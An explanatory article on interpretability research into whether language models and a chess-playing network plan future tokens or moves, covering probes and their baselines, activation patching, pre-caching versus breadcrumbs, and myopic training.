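# Future Words and Chess Moves Read from Hidden States: Planning or By-product?

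## What does it mean to read a future word or move from a network?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It gives every possible next piece a probability, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. This procedure doesn't require the network to work out anything beyond the next piece. Yet researchers can often predict later words from the numbers inside a network before it produces them, and they have recovered good moves for future turns from a chess-playing network. These findings suggest planning, but the features a network computes for its current step may simply happen to predict what follows. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the networks compute and what researchers do when they "read" something from one.

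### How a language model produces a word

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given the opening of a nursery rhyme, "Humpty Dumpty sat on", a competent model continues with "a" and then "wall". If we count every word as one token for simplicity, "wall" is two tokens after "on".

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that treats a text as a row of positions, one per token. Each position starts with a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its token, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. GPT-J-6B, the model that Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, examined for traces of later words, has 28 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey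 of research on network internals, describe each layer as adding two contributions to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions, so the hidden state at "on" can contain information from "Humpty". The feed-forward part transforms the hidden state at each position separately. Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, the state can keep information from earlier layers that no later layer uses.

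In a language model, attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "on" can use information from "Humpty", "Dumpty" and "sat", but not from "a" or "wall". If a researcher finds "wall" in that hidden state, it can't have come from the rest of the line. After the last layer, a final step converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. The network uses the same weights at every position. Developers run the network over existing text and calculate a loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token. If the token after "on" is "a" and the network gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss there is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training then changes the weights in small steps to lower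 the total loss over all positions.

This objective can train a hidden state to help with predictions beyond the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) points out that one could reasonably expect a hidden state to contain only what helps with the next token, which at "on" would be whatever favours "a". But later positions attend to earlier ones, so the loss at "a", where the right answer is "wall", depends partly on the hidden state at "on". Training can therefore change what the network computes at "on" because the change improves the prediction at "a". *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) identifies this training signal as the way a network could learn to prepare for later tokens, even though its only task at each position is to predict the next one. Such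 preparation could be useful because the model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, and a difficult word may need work that starts early.

### What a probe measures

A hidden state is thousands of unlabeled numbers. To test whether it encodes a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from hidden states while the network stays fixed. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and converts the result into probabilities, giving softmax(Wh + b). To probe for a later token, researchers run the network over many texts and store each hidden state with the token that appears two positions later. They then fit W and b to some of these pairs and measure accuracy on the rest.

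Suppose that such a probe, given the hidden state at "on", answers "wall". Three explanations fit:

- The model prepared the word. Having "wall" ready at "on" paid off in training because it helped after "a", even if it did nothing for the prediction of "a" itself. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching.
- Recognising the verse already served the present token. In this rhyme "a" follows "on", where another sentence might have "the" or "his", and a hidden state that identifies the rhyme also gives away the wall. Wu and colleagues call such traces breadcrumbs.
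- The probe learned the association itself. The hidden state contains little more than the words so far, and the probe picked up from its own training pairs that "Humpty Dumpty" goes with "wall".

If a probe works out the future word or move itself instead of reading it from the hidden state, its accuracy is almost no evidence about the model. Researchers check for this with baselines, the simplest of which is a count of token frequencies. "York" follows "New" so often that a table of word pairs can predict it without a neural network. Pal and colleagues built such a table from 900,000 documents, and it predicted the token after next with 20.1% accuracy. A probe has to beat that figure before its accuracy is much evidence about hidden states.

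Another baseline applies the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a probe to predict a future move and got 92% accuracy on the trained network, against 15% on a randomly initialised copy. The gap can be much smaller. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed an older language network, ELMo, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer of the trained network and 96.3% on a version that kept ELMo's word vectors but processed their context with untrained layers.

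Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check, the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real parts of speech, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Their linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A slightly larger probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang argued that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the hidden states it is given.

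For the nursery rhyme, a control task would pair each opening with an arbitrary word, such as "Humpty Dumpty" with "teapot" and "Jack and Jill" with "ladder". If the probe learns to predict "teapot" as easily as "wall", then its correct prediction of "wall" is weak evidence about the model. It also helps to test the probe on rhymes that were not in its training pairs.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need baselines but objects to how control tasks provide them. Because each word gets a fixed random tag, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, which makes the task unlike language and rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on arbitrary labels fell substantially when the probes worked on a random network instead of a trained one. The score therefore depends partly on the hidden states and does not isolate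 what a probe can learn on its own. Researchers still use control tasks in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success on a task. Because success rates differ by position in the text, such probes could score well merely by detecting a hidden state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link between labels and individual questions. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

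### From presence to use

A probe that beats its baselines shows that a simple function can extract information from a hidden state, but the network may not use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the judgement. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense in the networks' sentence vectors, with about 82% accuracy for the simplest network against a chance level of 50%. They did just as well as probes on a network trained on examples with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. In a further comparison, replacing these with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy on the simplest network from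 84% to 60%.

To test use, researchers change the hidden state and observe what happens to the output. The most precise of the common methods is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the same part from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend two inputs that differ only in the respect under study. Another nursery rhyme supplies a partner for Humpty Dumpty: "Miss Muffet sat on" continues with "a tuffet". The next token is "a" in both cases, and the continuations part only at the token after it. The experiment then runs as follows:

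1. Run the model on "Miss Muffet sat on" and save the hidden state at "on" after some layer.
2. Run it on "Humpty Dumpty sat on", overwrite the hidden state at the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
3. Let the model write on, and see which noun it produces.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If the line becomes "Humpty Dumpty sat on a tuffet", the hidden state at "on" carried information that determined the later word. If the line still ends in "wall", the model may have got the word by another path, because at "a" it can attend directly to "Humpty Dumpty". The probe would then have read the correct word from a state that had no effect on the model's choice of that word.

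Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two conclusions that such an experiment can support. A state is necessary if replacing it destroys the original behaviour, and sufficient if inserting it elsewhere produces that behaviour. In the example, the loss of "wall" bears on necessity and the appearance of "tuffet" on sufficiency. A component can be sufficient without being necessary. If either of two components can supply "wall" on its own, disrupting one changes nothing, although restoring one would be enough to produce the word.

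Ablation is less precise than patching. The researcher sets a component's output to zero and checks what the network can no longer do. This removes everything the component carried, perhaps including the fact that the text is in English, whereas a patch between matched openings mainly changes what differs between them. Networks can also compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where backup components made up for about 70% of the missing effect, so a component can matter more than its ablation suggests. A narrower variant, amnesic probing, deletes only the direction in the hidden state that the probe reads. As Barez and colleagues note, a large drop in performance is evidence that the model used the information, but unchanged performance proves little, since other copies of the information may remain.

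Steering adds a chosen vector v to a hidden state h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, a researcher could average the hidden states over texts that lead up to "wall", subtract the average over texts that lead up to "tuffet", and add the difference to the hidden state at "on" in "The cat sat on". A rise in the probability of "wall" two tokens later would show that the direction influences the output, but not how the model normally arrives at the word. Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector may affect several features at once, or work through pathways that play no part in the ordinary computation.

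Experiments have measured the gap between what a probe can read from a network and what the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's hidden states down into thousands of features. Some features mattered heavily only to the probe, while others also affected whether the model answered "True" or "False". Removing 16 of the features that affected both flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. It found that middle-layer states influenced the count although probes could barely read it from them, while final-layer states had no influence although probes could read the count easily.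 So even if a probe failed to find "wall" at "on", the state there could still affect the output.

A successful patch shows that the model used what the hidden state at "on" contained, but it doesn't rule out either of the first two explanations of "wall". The hidden state may contain a trace of recognising the verse because that trace helps predict "a", and the same trace could help predict "wall" just as well as information prepared for that purpose. Whether the information is preparation or a by-product depends on what training rewarded.

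### Why the chess case differs

The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied is part of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. It is also a transformer, but its positions are the 64 squares of the board, and any square can attend to any other. The network takes in one board and outputs probabilities over the legal moves. After the opponent replies, it receives the new board as a separate input and computes everything from scratch.

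So Leela has no later position for which it could store information. A language model's hidden state at "on" can encode "wall" without affecting the prediction of "a", because the next position can attend to that state. If the hidden state on a chess square represents the player's following turn, it can matter only by changing the move the network chooses now. "Look-ahead" therefore has two senses. For language models, it means that later tokens can be decoded from an earlier state, whatever their role there. In chess, it means that the network uses represented future moves to choose its present one, which is a stronger claim. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and that of Pal and colleagues, who did not focus on whether later tokens influence the current prediction.

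Preparation for later positions therefore can't explain the result in chess, but the other two explanations remain. The probe may have learned some chess of its own. Its 15% score on the random network makes this less of a worry but doesn't rule it out, since a trained network may give the probe much more useful information to calculate with. A readable future move may also be a by-product, if the network picks its move by recognising a familiar pattern of attack and the same pattern reveals where the next piece will go. Patching tests this more directly in chess than in language, because any effect of a represented future move has to appear in the present choice. In the nursery rhyme, a represented final word need not affect the next word, which is "a" whether the line ends in "wall" or "tuffet".

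## How much of the coming text can be read from a language model's hidden states?

Pal and colleagues made one of the first attempts to measure how much later text a single hidden state reveals. They used hidden states from GPT-J-6B to try to predict the next four tokens the model would produce. Later studies tried to predict broader properties of the text, from the subject of the next paragraph to the length of a whole answer, and several describe their findings as planning.

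### Decoding single tokens

GPT-J continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to support "New", since that is the next token. To find out whether it also contains "York" and "City", Pal and colleagues compared four methods:

1. A linear map takes the hidden state straight to a probability for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary.
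2. Another linear map predicts the final-layer hidden state that GPT-J will have at the later position. GPT-J's own last step then converts this predicted state into token probabilities.
3. A transplant copies the hidden state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", where it overwrites the state of the last token at the same layer. Nothing in that prompt calls for New York, so if GPT-J goes on to write "New York City", the information came with the transplanted state.
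4. A learned prompt replaces the generic words with ten trained vectors. Training adjusts these vectors, separately for each layer, so that a transplanted state yields its original continuation as reliably as possible. GPT-J's own weights stay fixed.

The learned prompts did best. For the token after next, they matched GPT-J's own prediction more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the table of word pairs. At layer 14, halfway through the network, the linear maps reached about 25% and the generic prompts about 20%. Accuracy on the next token was highest at the last layer, but the learned prompts predicted later tokens best from the middle layers. Much of the information about later words therefore seems to be in a form that GPT-J's remaining layers can decode but a linear map can't.

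The 48% figure is hard to interpret because the two transplant methods get help that the linear maps do not. When testing for "York", the experimenters add the correct token "New" to the prompt that received the transplant, and when testing for "City" they add "New York". This probably explains why the learned prompts still scored 46.9% on the fourth token ahead, where the linear maps had dropped to about 15%. GPT-J is likely to predict "York" after a prompt that ends in "about New" even without a transplant. Running GPT-J on the same prompts with the same added tokens and no transplanted state would be a stricter baseline than a table of word pairs, because GPT-J is a far better predictor.

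Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. Even among these, accuracy on the token after next rose from 26% where the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Names that run over several tokens were no easier to predict than other text, so memorised names can't account for the result.

As a control for their experiments on rhyme in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) measured how quickly information about future tokens declines with distance in ordinary text. They had three models, one each from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, continue passages from the Pile, the collection of text on which GPT-J was trained. They then used linear probes to predict the token k positions ahead, counting a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy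 fell steadily as k grew. At k = 8, it was no better at any layer of any model than a baseline that uses only overall token frequencies.

This limit applies to linear probes trained on 1,000 passages, and the hidden states may contain more information. In GPT-J, the learned prompts recovered about twice as much as the linear maps did from the same layer. The control is still a useful baseline. If a linear probe can predict a particular word eight tokens ahead, something about that text or task must make the word unusually easy to read from the hidden states.

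Reasoning text shows a similar decline. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, on 12 tasks. They trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B and of a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the tasks. On the smaller model, the probes' top-five accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then generally fell. It held up further ahead only on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as counting through a list of digits, because the pattern determines much of the later text.

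### From words to topics and whole answers

A model's hidden states might encode the subject of the coming text long before they encode its exact wording, and a test on exact tokens would miss this. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to reconstruct the whole next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at the blank line before it. One method copied the states from all layers into an otherwise empty prompt and had the model generate text from there. The other trained a linear map from the states to a vector that summarises the coming paragraph, then used a separate decoder to turn this vector into text.

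Each score is the cosine similarity between a vector for the reconstructed paragraph and one for the original, and equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Text written from an empty prompt scored 0.20, and text that the model regenerated with the full context scored 0.82. The transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph, with no other context, gave 0.50, so the states at the blank line helped reconstruct the paragraph about as well as its first five tokens did.

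The subject of the original text survived better than its details. A language model judged that 76% of the linear map's paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details and supporting facts with the original. For the transplant, these figures were 43% and 15%. Attempts to decode an outline of the entire document from the end of the prompt were less successful, and only 24% showed even minimal overlap in detail.

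These comparisons don't account for information from the prompt. Each prompt specified a type of document, a title and a short list of topics. A hidden state that merely retains "an article about ancient Mayan architecture" contains a good deal of information about the next paragraph, and neither the empty prompt nor the five-token baseline had access to it. An experiment on timing partly addresses this problem. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on two unrelated topics and transplanted the states from successive tokens. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it. The second topic evidently becomes more prominent in the model's hidden states when it reaches the break. But the topic also starts to matter for the next token at that point, because the opening words of a paragraph depend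 on its subject.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, probed earlier still, at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used small neural networks to predict six attributes of the coming answer:

- its length in tokens;
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem;
- the animal that a story would introduce;
- the option that the model would pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning;
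- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth.

The probes beat chance on all six attributes, in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and in their base versions. They were less accurate but still beat chance when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, for example on two different collections of short stories. Probes generally scored higher on larger models in the same family. They also predicted answer length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it themselves, but this comparison favors the probes, because a probe trains on thousands of recorded lengths and the model gets an instruction or a few examples.

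As the models wrote their answers, the probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an overall plan, then a phase of local word choice, then a clearer view of the outcome. However, they trained these probes at the end of the prompt and applied them unchanged to later positions. The dip could mean that the information had changed form and the probes no longer fitted it.

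### Measuring shared information without a trained classifier

Because a probe may do some of the work itself, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for a measure that doesn't rely on one. They compressed the hidden states of the whole prompt, from every layer but the last, into a single code from a fixed list. They did the same with the final-layer state at a later position, which determines the token the model chooses there. Counting how often each pair of codes occurs together gives the mutual information between them:

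I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes a and b. It is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and larger the more it helps.

The results depended strongly on the task. In small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's hidden states shared with later choices fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. Other models learned to write a route from a start point to a goal, given a network's links in random order. In these models, the shared information stayed high along the route. On short routes with two intermediate points, the prompt's states shared more information with the choice of the second point than with the choice of the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, though they note that the last step may simply be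 less uncertain.

Each of these puzzles had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct route, its hidden states on the prompt also contained information about the other. They shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy on short routes, and 1.45 times as much on long routes. Because the points are numbered randomly in each puzzle, statistics about common word pairs like "New York" are little help here. This makes the result some of the better evidence that a model works on later steps before it starts writing.

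Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their prompt code includes the lower layers, which stay close to the input, so some of the shared information may come from the list of links itself. Avoiding a probe does not solve this problem, because two quantities can share information simply by depending on the same text.

### What the text already gives away

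Much of this research infers planning directly from successful decoding. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) uses regressions to predict later values in a response from the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and takes success as a sign of forward planning. Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans its response if a probe makes non-trivial predictions about that response. Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning at a given scale if someone can decode content of that scale before the model generates it.

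Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject this step with a counterexample. Suppose a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could learn to predict from the hidden state at "6" that the token five positions later will be "16". But the model doesn't need to represent 16 at that point, because it can get there by adding two at each step. In a case this simple, a baseline would expose the problem, since a table that pairs each number with the number ten higher would do as well as the probe. Researchers may not think of the right baseline when the regularity is less obvious.

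Xu and colleagues found such a case in a task called Parity, which asks whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. A probe could predict quite accurately from the first few tokens of the reasoning how long the reasoning would be. It needs only the length of the list to do this, not a plan of the model's steps, because the model works through the digits one by one and a longer list means longer reasoning. In another task, the model has to decide whether a chain of links connects two points. The length of the reasoning then depends on the path between the points, which can't be determined from the length of the input, and the probe predicted it poorly.

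Parity also provides the reverse case: the digits fix the correct answer before the model writes a word, yet the probe for the answer stayed at chance until the model had counted the last digit. Its probability for the right answer then jumped from 0.51 to 0.97. The digits also determine the length of the reasoning, which a probe can find immediately because it is easy to work out. The answer takes many steps to work out, so the probe finds it only after the model has carried them out.

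On easier questions about common knowledge, the earliest hidden states contained a hint of the answer. But the probes that read it were less accurate than the same model answering without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues regard these early signals as rough pattern matching and see no evidence of a worked-out plan in them.

The same distinction applies to whole answers. Dong and colleagues had their models choose the most probable token at every step, so the prompt determines the whole answer, including its length, the animal it mentions and its final choice. Any hidden state that preserves enough of the prompt therefore contains these attributes in principle. A successful probe shows that an attribute is easy to extract from the state, but not that the model has already extracted it.

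### A reply, and a test

Researchers who speak of planning have a reasonable answer to the even-numbers example. Dong and colleagues found that small probes were enough to read the attributes, and that different attributes became readable at different depths. The story's animal and the multiple-choice answer were most readable in the later layers. If the probes had merely learned associations with the words of the prompt, the first layers should have worked about as well. Dong and colleagues conclude that the attributes come from learned computation and that simple statistical correlation can't explain them. A story opening also doesn't determine its continuation the way "6" determines "8". "One day, a girl named Mia went for a walk" is compatible with almost any animal, and the probe predicts which one this particular model will generate.

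Pochinkov and colleagues take a more modest position, offering a testable definition of planning that doesn't depend on the mechanism. They concede that a complex probe may infer a plan that isn't there and that a failed probe doesn't rule one out. Their position is consistent, but the model that counts in twos also plans under such a definition, so knowing that a model plans in this sense tells us little about how it produces its text.

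The evidence from layers makes it unlikely that the probes did all the computation themselves. It shows that the network computes something that can be used to guess the animal, but this might be only the story's setting and tone. If walks in this model's stories usually lead to birds, a state that represents "a walk outdoors" will predict a bird before the model has selected one. One way to check would be to train the probe on a different model's hidden states for the same prompts. If these predicted the first model's animals equally well, the information would be mainly in the text.

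Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model uses the information the probe reads. They repeated the animal experiment with 1,000 story openings, kept the cases with the four most common animals, and trained probes on the state at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probes by F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, close to the original result. Scores were near 0.6 for two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 for the rest.

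Hanna and Ameisen then used activation patching. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the state at the last token, at all layers, with the state from the second prompt. The story switched to the second animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. They add that the continuations do little to set up a particular animal. In one story "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious.

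This is strong evidence against treating the probed state as the plan for the story, though Hanna and Ameisen mention two qualifications. Llama-3-8B responded to the patch more than the other models did, and several features may jointly determine the animal, in which case an experiment would have to change all of them. The patch also replaced the state at only one position, so the model could still attend to the opening sentence at earlier positions when it had to name an animal. It may have selected the animal only then, or the earlier positions may have held a decision that outweighed the patched state.

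## How can one test whether a model prepares for later tokens on purpose?

Patching a hidden state can show that it affects a later word, but not why training produced a state with that effect. To investigate why, Wu and colleagues trained one network normally and another so that no position could learn to help a later one. They then measured how much preparation improves prediction by comparing how well the two networks predicted.

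### What "deliberate" means

A pre-cached feature arises because it is likely to be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the present prediction, whereas a breadcrumb arises because it helps the present prediction and can also be useful at later positions. Wu and colleagues call pre-caching "deliberate" and breadcrumbs "unintentional", with both words in quotation marks. Neither word refers to an intention in the network. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, and preparation is deliberate in this sense if the feature arose because it lowered the loss at later positions.

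A feature can therefore concern the future without being pre-caching. A network choosing between "a" and "an" needs some information about the noun that follows, so working out the noun early helps it predict the article. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2023) gives another example from chess, where predicting the next move may require working out how the opponent will reply several moves later. In both cases, information about the future helps the network predict the present token, so it would not count as preparation under Wu and colleagues' test.

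### What normal training rewards

Each training step computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the total loss. Because the network uses the same weights θ at every position, the gradient doesn't show where a change has its effect. A change might lower the loss because position 5 now predicts its own next token better, or because it now passes useful information to position 9.

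To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss ℓ becomes a sum over pairs of positions:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with every copy θᵢ set equal to θ

Here i is the position that does the computing, and j is the position where the loss arises. *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary that one of the paper's authors reviewed, explains a single term as a small experiment. Change the weights slightly at position i, leave them alone everywhere else, and see how much the loss at position j changes. If j comes before i, it doesn't change at all, because attention runs only backwards. A text with three positions has six terms left:

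| Position computing (i) | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | preparation | preparation |
| 2 | none | present | preparation |
| 3 | none | none | present |

The diagonal terms, where j = i, improve each position's own prediction. The off-diagonal terms, where j is later than i, reward position i for computing something that lowers the loss at position j. A sequence of 64 tokens, the length Wu and colleagues used in most of their experiments, has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal terms, although many of the off-diagonal terms may be tiny.

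The two kinds of term can conflict. In an invented example, a small change at "on" lowers the probability of "a" there from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises the probability of "wall" at the next position from 0.50 to 0.60. The loss at "on" rises by about 0.06 and the loss at "a" falls by about 0.18. The diagonal term for "on" alone would lead training away from the change, but the off-diagonal term has the opposite sign and is larger, so normal training makes the change.

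In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld argues that such conflicts arise only when a network's capacity is limited. A network with enough capacity could compute everything useful for the current token and for later ones without a trade-off. In a real network, the same few thousand numbers have to serve both purposes.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, divided the gradient in the same way and tested whether the two purposes compete. Their modified transformer has two positions for each token. The first reads the token and can be attended to by all later positions. The second predicts the next token and can be attended to only by later positions within a short window, usually 64 tokens. With the same number of parameters, this design reached a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes they trained, from 53 million to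 1.7 billion. The improvement grew from 0.042 at the smallest size to 0.068 at the largest.

The extra positions also give the network more computation, which could explain the improvement even if the two purposes don't compete. Monea and colleagues therefore trained another version that had the extra positions but used one of them for both purposes. It also beat the standard transformer, but its loss was about 0.02 higher than that of the separated design at every size. Competition between the two purposes therefore seems to make predictions modestly worse, which would be hard to explain if preparation never interfered with the present prediction.

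No term in the sum rewards a network for choosing words that make the rest of the text easier to predict. During training, the next token comes from an existing text, regardless of what the network predicted. A position can help later ones only through its hidden states, and Wu and colleagues blocked this route.

### Removing the incentive

Myopic training keeps the diagonal terms and deletes the off-diagonal ones, so the loss at one position can no longer change what earlier positions compute. janus had already described a version that blocks the training signal inside attention, and had tried it in informal experiments without publishing figures.

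Attention is the right place for the block because it is the only route between positions. Position i computes a query vector qᵢ, and every position j up to and including i supplies a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. Position i then receives a weighted average of the values:

yᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

A position whose key matches the query well gets a large weight. The keys and values are the hidden states multiplied by two matrices, W_K and W_V. In normal training, the loss at i sends a signal back through kⱼ and vⱼ to whatever produced the hidden state at j. Wu and colleagues interrupt it as follows:

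1. Copy the hidden state at each earlier position and detach the copy, so that the gradient calculation treats it as a constant.
2. Multiply the copies by W_K and W_V to get the earlier keys and values.
3. For position i itself, use the ordinary key and value.
4. Compute the attention output, the loss and the gradient as usual.

The copies contain the same numbers as the originals, so they change how the network learns but not its predictions at that step. A myopically trained network can still attend to everything in earlier hidden states, and it can learn to use them better because the loss at i still adjusts W_K and W_V. But it can't learn to make an earlier hidden state more useful to later positions, so any benefit it gets from earlier states comes from breadcrumbs.

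Rofin and colleagues describe the block as coming one step later, after the multiplication by W_K and W_V. These matrices then learn only from each position's attention to itself. That version restricts how the network learns to read earlier states as well as how it learns to prepare them, so a network trained with it may do worse partly because it reads those states poorly.

Myopic training can prevent a model from learning entire mechanisms. Rofin and colleagues give the example of the induction head, which continues a repeated phrase. Suppose that "Humpty Dumpty" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is another "Humpty". In one layer, the position of the earlier "Dumpty" stores the information that the token before it was "Humpty". In a later layer, the current position looks up that information and copies the token there, "Dumpty". If storing the previous token never helps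 prediction at the position that stores it, myopic training doesn't teach the model to do so, and the later layer can't locate the token to copy.

In ordinary text, however, the previous token often helps predict the next one. For example, what follows "Dumpty" depends on whether the word before it was "Humpty". The record could then arise as a breadcrumb, so the same mechanism would be available without preparation. How much myopic training hurts performance therefore depends on the data as well as the network.

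### When is a network myopic?

It might seem natural to call a network myopic if it minimises the loss at each position separately. With shared weights, this doesn't work. The loss at position 9 depends on what the weights compute at positions 1 to 8, so minimising it would reward preparation again. Wu and colleagues instead hold the past fixed. The weights θ̃ are myopic if

θ = θ̃ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

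The last entry in the brackets gives the weights used at position i, and the other entries give the weights used at earlier positions. Under this definition, when θ̃ is used at the earlier positions, no other weights would do better than θ̃ at the present predictions, summed over all positions.

Deleting terms from the gradient doesn't guarantee that training reaches such weights. Normal training moves down a single loss surface. Myopic training improves the present while treating the past as fixed, but both use the same weights, so each step also changes the past. Suppose a network has one weight, whose best present setting is always 1 plus half its past setting. If the past setting starts at 0, the best present setting is 1. Once the past also uses 1, the best present setting becomes 1.5, then 1.75, and the sequence approaches 2. If the best present setting were 1 plus twice the past setting,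 the sequence would go 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and never settle.

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to myopic weights, given a suitable step size, if the summed loss meets three conditions:

- It is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate as the weights change.
- It is strongly convex. Its surface is a single bowl that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point.
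- It is forward-biased, which means roughly that the loss depends more on the weights at the present position than on those at earlier ones. Formally, the second derivatives with respect to the present weights, plus the mixed second derivatives between past and present weights, must form a positive definite matrix with a bounded condition number. With a squared-error loss in the one-weight example, this sum is 1 − 0.5 when the setting follows half the past value, and 1 − 2 when it follows twice the past value. Only the first is positive.

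Real networks don't satisfy these conditions. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives different weights with exactly the same output, so the loss has many equally low points and can't be strongly convex. Wu and colleagues argue that forward bias is plausible because the past affects the present only through attention, while the present weights also act through the feed-forward part, but they don't measure it. The theorem makes the method reasonable in a simplified case, but it doesn't guarantee that training a transformer this way finds the best myopic network, or even a myopic one.

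### The myopia gap and the local bonus

The myopia gap compares the best that networks can do with and without preparation:

myopia gap = lowest loss of any myopic network − lowest loss of any network

The gap can't be negative, because the networks in the second term include the myopic ones. It is a property of an architecture and a dataset, not of a particular trained network. The breadcrumbs hypothesis, stated precisely, is that the gap is small for the architecture and data in question. A large gap means good predictions require pre-caching.

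Nobody can find the best possible networks, so Wu and colleagues estimate the gap by training one network of each kind on the same data for the same number of steps. A reviewer of the *distillation* post asked whether this disadvantages the myopic network, which might learn more slowly. One author replied that they knew of no fairer comparison, and that any disadvantage would make the gap look larger than it is. This is a good defence when the gap is small, as it was for GPT-2. Slow learning could still explain a large gap, and only longer training or the shape of the learning curve can make that explanation less likely.

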